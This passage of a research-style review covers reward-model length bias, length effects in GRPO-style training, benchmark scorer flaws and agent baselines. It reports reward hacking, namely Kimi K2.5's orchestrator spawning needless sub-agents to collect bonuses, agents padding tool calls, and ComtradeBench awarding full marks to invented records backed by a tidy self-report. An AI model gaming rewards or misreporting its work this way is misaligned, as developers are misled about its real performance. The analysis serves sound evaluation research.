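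Some of that loss may be deserved, because a small model wrote the expanded answers and could have added mistakes. But removing a single direction recovered most of the loss in three of the four newer models, which suggests that the answers were still recognisably right.

The same four models tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, a mixed set of test prompts, with rank correlations between length and score from 0.27 to 0.47. So a reward model can favour long answers in general and still score a correct answer lower when it is expanded. A developer who looked only at the overall correlation might add a length penalty and lower the scores of expanded maths answers even further.

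The correction had little effect on performance elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new maths questions, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Why wrong answers can grow longer in reasoning training

For maths and code, an answer key or a set of tests can replace the reward model. Length by itself then earns no reward. Answers still grew steadily longer while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. Many researchers took this growth as a sign of deeper reasoning, but Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that part of it may come from the training algorithm, GRPO.

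GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and computes an advantage for each one,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because GRPO averages the loss over the answer's tokens, each token gets a push proportional to Aᵢ divided by the answer's length.

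Suppose two of four answers are right and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000, each token gets a push of −0.001 in the first and −0.0001 in the second. Training discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as strongly, even though both answers got the same score. When answers are right, training encourages each token of a short one more strongly than each token of a long one. The model therefore learns to write shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

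*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this account with an experiment on a simpler training method. The model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than the model trained only on right ones.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. In their runs, it kept wrong answers from growing longer and longer. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula does not include it.

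*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and university partners, addresses the same problem by weighting every token in the group equally, whichever answer it belongs to. Its developers had seen gibberish and repetition in overlong answers go largely unpenalized. They also say that under the original method the model learns too little from good long answers, because each token in them counts for less.

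### Penalties for overlong answers

Training runs also set a hard limit on length and cut off any answer that reaches it. A common default is to punish every truncated answer. The DAPO team objects that this can penalise sound reasoning merely for running long, and so confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. They first tried leaving truncated answers out of the loss altogether, then added a penalty that starts gradually. With |y| for the answer's length, L for the limit and C for the width of the penalty zone below it, the penalty is

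- 0 if |y| ≤ L − C,
- ((L − C) − |y|) / C if L − C < |y| ≤ L,
- −1 if |y| > L.

In their runs, L was 20,480 tokens and C was 4,096, so the penalty zone began at 16,384. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone and gets a penalty of (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5, which is added to the correctness reward of +1 or −1.

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if right | Total if wrong |
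|---|---|---|---|
| up to 16,384 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Even the longest permitted right answer earns 0, which is more than the −1 for a short wrong one. If the penalty had no floor, a long right answer could earn less than a short wrong one.

DAPO added its changes one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and tested each version on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Leaving out truncated answers, so that they were no longer punished, raised the score to 36%. Changing the limits on each update then raised it to 38%, the gradual length penalty to 41%, and equal token weights to 42%. The last change, skipping questions where the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, raised it to 50%. Each gain depends on the changes already in place, and a 3-point gain is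 about one problem. Still, the score rose both after removing the penalty on truncated answers and after adding a milder one, so the form of a length penalty seems to matter as well as its size.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a different problem with strict budgets. Models trained under them often could not use extra tokens later on hard problems that needed them, and cut their reasoning short instead. Moonshot's remedy, Toggle, alternates between a phase in which the model may write up to the maximum length and one in which a right answer earns its reward only if it fits a budget. Moonshot sets the budget for each problem from the lengths of earlier correct answers. It applies the budget only to problems the model already solves often enough, so that the model does not have to give up accuracy for brevity while still learning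 to solve them.

Toggle cut the output of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by 25–30% with almost no loss in performance. Much of the removed text was repeated verification and mechanical calculation, which suggests that many of the model's extra checks had not been improving its answers.

### How a small tool-call bonus can dominate training

Developers may also reward an action because it often helps. Suppose the team behind the refund agent wants it to look up orders instead of guessing, and adds 0.05 to the reward for every tool call. A successful refund earns a reward of 1, so the bonus for each call is small by comparison.

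In a hard case, all four sampled attempts fail. Two make one call each, and the other two make three calls each by repeating the same lookup. Their rewards are 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. GRPO therefore assigns advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, as if the attempts with repeated lookups had succeeded and the others had failed. A bonus ten times smaller would produce the same advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

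Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give advantages of only ±0.05. DAPO would skip the question because every attempt failed. The team could also give the bonus only when the refund succeeds, so that empty calls in failed attempts add no reward. But if all four attempts succeeded and differed only in their number of calls, ordinary GRPO would still push the agent towards more calls. Capping the bonus at one useful lookup would remove that incentive, provided the evaluator can identify useful lookups.

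### Kimi K2.5's reward for parallel agents

Moonshot used bonuses of this kind to train Kimi K2.5 as an orchestrator, an agent that can split a task and hand the parts to sub-agents working at the same time. Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, so a change in the result is easier to trace to the orchestrator's decisions. The reward is

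r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The term r_parallel is a bonus for starting sub-agents. Moonshot added it because an orchestrator in training tends to settle into doing all the work itself, which the report calls serial collapse, and then can't learn when delegating would help.

That bonus allowed reward hacking, because the orchestrator could increase it by starting many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task. The report calls this "spurious parallelism". The term r_finish counters it by rewarding the share of sub-agents that complete their assignments. This discourages abandoned or impossible assignments, but in principle an orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by assigning trivial tasks.

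Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result. The Kimi announcement describes this as encouraging parallelism early and focusing on task success later. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) interprets the reduction as a guard against orchestrators that earn bonuses by creating unnecessary sub-agents or padding parallel work.

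Moonshot also changed how it counts steps. In each stage of a task, only the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest sub-agent count:

critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent).

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 4, 5 and 12 steps. The stage takes 1 + 12 = 13 critical steps. If the orchestrator splits the longest job into two halves of 6 steps, the total falls to 7. Adding ten idle sub-agents to the original three leaves the total at 13, so they bring no advantage or disadvantage under the step limit, although each one uses computing power. Once the bonuses have gone, the orchestrator gains nothing by starting idle sub-agents, but it also gains little by stopping if they don't affect the result.

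During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. The finished system scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for the same model working alone. Much of that gap may be due to the single agent's limited context. When it could discard old material, the single agent reached 74.9%, 3.5 points behind the full system.

These comparisons test the whole system against a single agent, so they can't show what either bonus contributed. *Orchestration Traces* notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail, including ablations (runs with one component removed), for others to reproduce the method. It is also unclear what r_parallel rewards. *Orchestration Traces* describes it as a reward for real speed-up over working in sequence, while Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating sub-agents. A bonus for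 measured speed-up would be much harder to collect with idle sub-agents than a bonus for creating them.

An outside test suggests that a readiness to work in parallel doesn't always save time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 worked in parallel more often than any other model tested. Its speedup, the time the same steps would take in sequence divided by the time they actually took, was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which worked in parallel slightly less often. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest speedup with only a moderate rate of parallel work. These results would fit with some of Kimi K2.5's habit having outlasted the bonus. But Qwen3.5 also had a high rate, and the test did not examine how any of the models had learned to delegate.

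### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A length penalty may make answers shorter but worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times for 600 steps. Because the penalty changes the evaluator, they compared the settings on separate benchmarks.

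| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the probability that a right answer carries higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would be chance. The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended, but the model became less accurate and more confident. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift.

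Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to earn reward moved from length to confidence. Leaving out expressions of doubt saves tokens and tends to raise the reward model's score. Fein and colleagues found that when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the accuracy of the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B in scoring it above a wrong one fell by 27 points on average.

This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the drop in accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points. Some of that loss may come from the model having less room to work out an answer. The penalty may also have been poorly matched to the reward model, which already gave lower scores to verbose correct answers in the maths test. The experiment covers one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

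Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published correction by Huang and colleagues, which removes the overall relation between reward and length. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average correlation, ignoring sign, from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools questions that need long answers with questions that need short ones, whereas training compares answers to the same question. Within questions, the four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school maths, all five reward models favoured longer answers, and one became 3.6 points less accurate at picking the best answer. The correction by Fein and colleagues did better, improving AlpacaEval results for four of the five reward models. The Lamparth and Fein papers share authors, so this comparison is between their own method and a rival one.

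The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because training moves the model towards answers that may not be in the collection. In the proof, four different starting models get identical scores on the collection, but training them with the same corrected reward leads to four different outcomes.

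Of 30 papers on correcting such biases, 25 did not give enough evidence to show that their methods worked. Thirteen of these did not measure real quality after optimisation, and the other 12 reported an improvement but did not track enough side effects to rule out the bias having moved elsewhere. The remaining five papers proposed methods that lowered real quality in at least one setting, either in their own results or in the re-test.

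Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction on at least two starting models, either in a short training run or by having the corrected reward model pick the best of many answers. They also recommend reporting correctness together with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). This check can detect a shift to another feature only if it measures that feature.

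## A benchmark that graded the agent's report instead of its data: ComtradeBench

In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable data service, cleans them and submits them for a score out of 100. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had built the benchmark, later found that a script with no language model scored almost as well as the best models, and that invented records scored exactly as well as real ones. They call this a double measurement confound, because the scaffold made the decisions that the benchmark was supposed to test, and the scorer checked the submission's form instead of its content.

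### Fetching and cleaning trade records

The simulated data service delivers records in pages. An agent has three tools, which read the task, fetch a page and submit the results. Some requests fail because of a rate limit or a server error. The service also repeats records, changes the order of pages between calls, and mixes in summary rows that would inflate any total. The agent has to retry failed requests, collect every page, and remove the duplicates and summary rows. It then submits the cleaned records with metadata, such as the number of rows, and a log of its actions.

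The ten tasks range from a single page of 800 records to a mixture of faults with a halved request budget. A random seed determines the records, so the developers can reproduce the correct set. A fixed program, not a model judge, awards points under a six-part rubric.

### A script that scored like a frontier model

In the released agent, the scaffold handles nearly everything the faults are meant to test. It retries failed requests, works through the pages, removes duplicates and summary rows, and assembles the submission. The model only makes a few decisions, such as which query to run and when to stop.

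*ComtradeBench*, the developers' release post, reports an average score of 96.8 for a script with no model. Moonshot AI's Kimi and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each averaged 97.5, with identical scores on all ten tasks. The developers took the script's result as a sign that the benchmark was well calibrated and solvable. Ordinary programs are good at cleaning records, so the script's high score doesn't prove that the scorer is faulty, but it does show that an agent can get a near-perfect score without a language model.

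GPT-5 averaged 93.2 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 89.3, both below the script, mostly because of one task whose faults get worse as the agent progresses. On that task, GPT-5 made two tool calls, while Kimi and Claude made seven. GPT-5 lost points for efficiency and for leaving a sparse log. Llama's score on the same task ranged from 18.7 to 97.5 across runs.

### Full marks for invented records

Zhang and colleagues tested the unmodified grading program with three prepared submissions for a task with 2,345 true records. One contained no records, one contained 2,345 invented records, and one contained the true records. All three came with tidy metadata and the same log of a well-run job.

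| Part of the rubric | Intended to measure | Maximum | Empty file | Invented records | True records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | All expected rows, with the right values | 30 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Completeness | No missing records | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Robustness | Fault handling, with logged evidence | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Efficiency | Requests used, compared with the minimum | 15 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
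| Data quality | No duplicates or summary rows | 15 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Observability | A structured log of the run | 10 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Total | | 100 | 64.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

The totals, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.648, 0.987 and 0.987. The empty file got full marks for completeness although every record was missing. To score correctness, the program checked the number of rows against the number the agent had declared. No part of the rubric compared the submitted records with the true ones.

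An agent could also lose points even when its data was correct. On a smaller task with 25 records, the true records scored 0.980 with consistent metadata. When Zhang and colleagues paired the same records with metadata that contradicted them, the score fell by 0.398 to about 0.58, less than the 0.645 that an empty file earned on the same task.

Giving points for a log is reasonable in itself. The developers argue that a data pipeline nobody can audit is not ready for production, and the rubric gives observability only 10 points. The larger problem is that the program also used the agent's own account to determine whether the data was correct.

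### Points lost with a missing log

An early run lost points because its log did not mention retries. An early version of *ComtradeBench*, written under the name MateFin, reported that a Moonshot model scored 83.7 on the rate-limit task and 84.3 on the server-error task, about 11 points below the script on each. It did slightly better than the script on the other six tasks. The scaffold had retried the failed requests automatically, but the robustness points required evidence in the log.

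The developers first blamed the prompt, then tested that explanation. With a context of about 8,000 tokens, the model got 0 of the 15 robustness points on both tasks. With 128,000 tokens and the same prompt, it got 12, which accounts for the entire rise in its total score on each task. In the shorter context, the record of the retry had dropped out before it could reach the log. Adding a scratchpad for noting events, the developers' original proposed remedy, made no further difference. The test used a single seed, but it suggests that the model needed a longer context rather than more instructions.

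The developers also used the score as a training reward with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model started with an average reward of about 0.987 and almost no variation between attempts, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The model might have been handling an easy task well, but invented records with a tidy report would have earned an equally high reward.

### Swapping the scaffold and the scorer

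To separate the two faults, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models with two scaffolds and graded every submission with two scorers. The original scaffold did the work as before. The minimal one left retries, paging, cleaning and submission to the model. The new scorer compared the submitted records with the true ones, using

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of submitted rows that are correct and R is the share of true records that the agent submitted. An agent that submits two-thirds of the records and no wrong rows scores 0.80. Duplicates and summary rows count as errors.

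The table shows the average over five seeds on the task with duplicate records.

| Model | Original scaffold, true data | Original scaffold, rubric | Minimal scaffold, true data | Minimal scaffold, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
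| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted exactly the same files, so replacing the scorer only raised every score from 0.987 to 1.000. With the minimal scaffold, GPT-5 still submitted perfect data every time but scored 0.768 under the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also submitted perfect data and scored 0.948, while Llama scored 0.523 without submitting any correct records.

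Both faults therefore need repair. Fixing only the scorer would produce an accurate grade of the scaffold's work, and fixing only the scaffold would leave the score dependent on the model's report of its own work.

Once the models did their own work, the rubric still ranked the four with perfect data above the other three. But the score differences among those four had nothing to do with the quality of their data, and a developer could easily mistake them for differences in ability.

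GPT-5's rubric score was 0.219 higher with the original scaffold than with the minimal one, although its data were perfect with both. The extra points probably came from the scaffold's log, metadata or efficient use of requests. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama, the original scaffold turned poor or missing data into perfect data. Someone choosing a complete system would want the score to include that help, which is a confound only when people read the score as a measure of the model.

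According to Zhang and colleagues, that reading holds only if the model makes every decision the benchmark is supposed to test, better work always earns a higher score, and the model's decisions vary in practice. In an intermediate version of the scaffold, the model's only choice was whether to retry or skip a failed request. The models never skipped in 120 runs, so the choice could not distinguish them. When any of these conditions fails, developers can give the decisions back to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

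The rubric also changed the result of one of the team's own experiments. Before collecting the data, they predicted that faults that get worse during a run would do more harm than constant faults of the same average strength. Under the rubric, GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower with worsening faults (95% interval 0.002 to 0.023), which met their criterion for confirmation. The difference disappeared when they compared the records from the same runs with the true records.

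### What the minimal scaffold measures

A minimal scaffold can also distort results. The models had to write out every cleaned record in one submission, at about 54 tokens per record. One task has 750 records, which would take roughly 40,000 tokens, but the models could write only 6,000 or 12,000. Zhang and colleagues left that task out of their averages. The same requirement partly explains Llama's score of zero. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when the scaffold wrote the file, but submitted an empty file when it had to write the file itself.

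GPT-4o's failures came from its reaction to an error message. In 30 further runs, it always began by requesting page 0, although the pages start at 1. The service rejected the request with a message that also invited a retry. In 14 runs, GPT-4o eventually tried page 1 and produced perfect data. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up and submitted an empty file with an accurate log. The original scaffold handled the paging itself, which hid this weakness.

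Average scores over five tasks, with ten runs each, ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar averages, 0.930 and 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 and Haiku's scored 0.787. The original leaderboard could not show such differences.

### Checks on other benchmarks

ComtradeBench's scoring fault seems unusual. Zhang and colleagues classified the scorers of nine benchmarks, partly by running them and partly by reading their code. Only ComtradeBench relied mainly on form and the agent's self-report. Six mainly graded outcomes, one checked tool calls against a specification, and one used a model judge.

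τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, is one of the six. Its scorer, which had rejected a corrupted database change, also rejected a wrong answer. The table gives the full results of the comparison that Zhang and colleagues made between τ-bench's four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
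| Tool calling with worked examples | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Actions written as text | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Written reasoning before each action | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

All three models scored lowest with the last scaffold, even though it tolerates malformed tool calls that end a run under the first. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.267 from the first scaffold to the last, a net loss of four tasks, but the difference between best and worst scaffold was not significant for any of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.733 with ordinary tool calling and 0.867 when rerun with no changes. The table is therefore only weak evidence that written reasoning hurt these models.

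A larger analysis gives better evidence that scaffolds matter for rankings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* covers benchmarks including τ-bench's airline tasks, with 23 models and three scaffolds. On its scale from 0 to 1, complete systems had ranking reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but the underlying models had only 0.15 to 0.84. Adding tasks has a limited effect. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

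V / (V + W / n),

where V is the variance due to lasting differences between models, W is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If W is half of V, the limit is 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.86 with three. In the benchmarks analyzed, unlimited tasks would have added at most about 0.10.

Replacing a state check with a model judge can bring back the problem of grading the agent's report instead of its data. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two methods on 2,160 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a run twice, but it agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of runs. Among 120 runs that people had labelled, 11 contained a database change that the shop's or airline's policy forbade. The judge passed at least 10 of those 11, and a stronger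 judge passed 6. When the stronger judge was given the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct runs. A simple rule that checked whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred also caught all 11, but the first check needs an answer key.

Im also tested scaffold components meant to prevent forbidden changes. They checked the evidence before a change, asked the agent to correct rejected changes, or stopped the run and handed it to a person. None significantly reduced the number of forbidden changes. In the runs that Im traced, the components rejected valid requests because the summary they received left out facts such as the order's status and the customer's authentication. The judge's approval of a polite conversation would not have revealed this interference.

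Outcome scorers make mistakes too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, and they disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them. Some state checks rejected valid alternative solutions, and others accepted an unchanged database as success. Vaghasiya and colleagues then built a benchmark that checks the facts first and uses a model judge only for qualities such as clear communication. The judge cannot overrule a failed fact check. This scorer agreed with experts 95.5% of the time.

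### An agent that does nothing

Running a script without a model can show how much of a score comes from the scaffold. An agent that does nothing can be run to measure how much score the evaluator awards for no work. Both runs test the evaluator, whereas simplicity baselines are serious alternatives to a complex agent.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. In the tasks the empty-response agent passes, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that looks up the booking, applies the rule and refuses leaves the database in the same state as one that never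 replies.

Agents with working tools can do worse than this. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 model configurations on the 50 airline tasks with one general-purpose scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but GPT-5 passed 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. Unlike the empty agent, an agent that can change bookings can also change one it should have left alone.

Errors in the benchmark may explain some of the low scores. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. The leaderboard now also offers a cleaned set with the other 26.

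Reporting separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that don't would be more informative than subtracting 38 points from every agent's score. The subtraction would not correct for the free credit, because a real agent can fail the tasks that require no change. With separate scores, the empty agent would get 100% on those tasks and 0% on the others, while a useful agent would need to do well on both.

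## Simple baselines against complex agents: the Princeton evaluations

In 2024 a group at Princeton University compared several coding agents with high reported scores to simple baselines. Trying again after a failed test worked about as well as the agents' debugging, reflection and search, and usually cost less. The group's later, much larger evaluation covered harder tasks and had more mixed results.

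### Re-testing agents on HumanEval

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems. Each describes a function, and hidden tests decide whether the submitted program is right. The first version of the Princeton paper, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), appeared in July 2024, and Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) published the revised version in May 2025. They re-ran three leading agents whose code was public:

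- Reflexion has the model write down why its program failed, then try again with that note in its context.
- LATS, or Language Agent Tree Search, treats candidate programs as branches of a tree and explores several alternatives. In these runs it could add three candidates at a time for up to eight rounds.
- LDB has one model write a program and a second model (or the same one) follow its execution step by step to find the fault, for up to ten rounds.

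They compared these with three baselines of their own, all of which stop as soon as a program passes the example tests in the problem description:

- Retry runs the same model up to five times at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the output is, but even at zero the model does not always write the same program.
- Warming also allows five attempts, but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 for the second and third and to 0.5 for the last two.
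- Escalation starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves after each failure to GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B, then GPT-4.

The table gives averages over five runs, in order of cost.

| Agent | Accuracy | Lowest and highest run | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | 72.0–76.2% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | 78.7–82.9% | $0.63 |
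| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% | $2.19 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 78.7–83.5% | $9.49 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |

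The best version of LDB scored 0.1 points higher than the warming baseline, a difference of less than one problem, and cost 2.6 times as much. LATS with GPT-4 scored 5 points lower than warming and cost 55 times as much.

LATS and Reflexion scored slightly below a single GPT-4 attempt, though the ranges overlap. The drop was clearer for Reflexion when Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Reflexion averaged 80.2% and the single attempt 86.5%, and Reflexion's best run scored lower than the single attempt's worst run. One possible cause is that Reflexion has the model write its own tests, and a faulty test can lead the agent to replace a correct program. Kapoor and colleagues did not check for this.

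With GPT-3.5, LDB and LATS scored more than 6 points higher than a single attempt. The experiment had no retry baseline for GPT-3.5, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from debugging or search and how much came from extra attempts. Kapoor and colleagues therefore leave open whether such methods help with writing code.

The agents' published scores had not settled this because their developers had used different evaluators. Reflexion's developers left out three problems that lacked example tests. LATS's developers left out four and graded programs with only some of the hidden tests, which added about 3 points to the score. The LDB paper attributed one set of starting programs to GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 had generated them.

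### The accuracy-cost frontier

An agent is on the accuracy-cost frontier if no alternative is both cheaper and more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues count mixtures as alternatives, because a developer can send a random share of the problems to one agent and the rest to another.

A single GPT-4 attempt costs $1.93 and scores 89.6%, and no other agent in the table beats it on both counts. But suppose a developer sends 56% of the problems to warming and 44% to escalation. On average this gives

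cost = 0.56 × $2.45 + 0.44 × $0.27 = $1.49,

accuracy = 0.56 × 93.2% + 0.44 × 85.0% = 89.6%.

The mixture matches GPT-4's accuracy for 23% less money, so a single GPT-4 attempt is not on the frontier. The $2.19 version of LDB, the only GPT-4 agent cheaper than warming, is not on it either, because a mixture with 88% warming costs the same and scores 92.2%, 1.2 points more than LDB.

The group also tested how additions to a prompt affect cost and accuracy. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, they measured how often an agent retrieved every article it needed. Adding only formatting instructions raised Llama-3 70B from 44.8% to 52.7% but lowered GPT-3.5 from 43.6% to 37.7%. With up to eight worked examples as well, GPT-3.5 reached between 47% and 50%, at about four times the original cost. A search that weighed the length of the examples against accuracy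 then reached 51% for less than half the cost of the longer prompts, so most of the extra text was apparently unnecessary.

### Why retrying is a demanding baseline

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a test reliably recognises success. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Any agent that retries after its code fails gets some of this benefit, whatever else it does between attempts. A reflection or debugging step therefore has to outperform the same number of plain retries before the gain can be attributed to it.

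Retrying replaces only programs that fail an example test, so it breaks almost no right answers. Its break-even accuracy is therefore close to 100%, and it can still help a model that is right 89.6% of the time.

The formula greatly overestimates the gain on HumanEval. With p = 0.896 and k = 5, it predicts 99.999%, but retry scored 92.0% and warming 93.2%. Of the roughly 17 problems that GPT-4 failed on its first attempt, retry solved about four and warming about six.

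One reason is that the attempts are not independent. A model that misreads a problem will probably misread it again, especially at temperature zero. In the extreme case, a model that always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth has p = 0.9 but gains nothing from further attempts. Warming varies the attempts more, which may explain its small lead over retry.

The tests are also imperfect. The agents could run only the examples in the problem description, while the hidden tests decided the score. HumanEval includes usable examples for 161 problems, and LDB's developers had added some for the other three. A wrong program that passes these examples ends the loop. If f is the share of wrong programs that do so, and right programs always pass, then even unlimited independent attempts only reach

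p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.896 and an invented f of 0.5, the limit is 94.5%. Kapoor and colleagues say this weakness is why escalation scored below GPT-4 alone, since some wrong programs from the cheaper models passed the examples and those problems were never sent to GPT-4.

### More reasoning often did not help

HumanEval problems are short, and GPT-4 already solved most of them. Many of the same researchers then built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It covers 21,730 attempts by agents at tasks, using nine models on nine benchmarks. The tasks range from web browsing and programming to scientific research and customer service, and the attempts cost about $40,000 in total. The most expensive configuration was on the accuracy-cost frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks.

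Higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons that used the same model, scaffold and benchmark. Accuracy fell in 17 comparisons, stayed the same in four and rose in 15. The abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

| Model | Settings compared | Lower | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
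| Claude Opus 4.1 | No reasoning, high | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No reasoning, high | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No reasoning, high | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| o4-mini | Low, high | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | | 17 | 4 | 15 |

The effect of extra reasoning varied widely and averaged a gain of about 0.4 points, so the results are better evidence that it is unreliable than that it does harm. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 54% to 32% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while o4-mini rose from 31% to 58% on USACO, a programming-competition benchmark. o4-mini's gain is better supported because it solved 83 more problems out of 307, while Claude Opus 4.1 completed 11 fewer tasks out of 50, on a benchmark with known errors. Most configurations ran only once, so many of the smaller changes could be noise.

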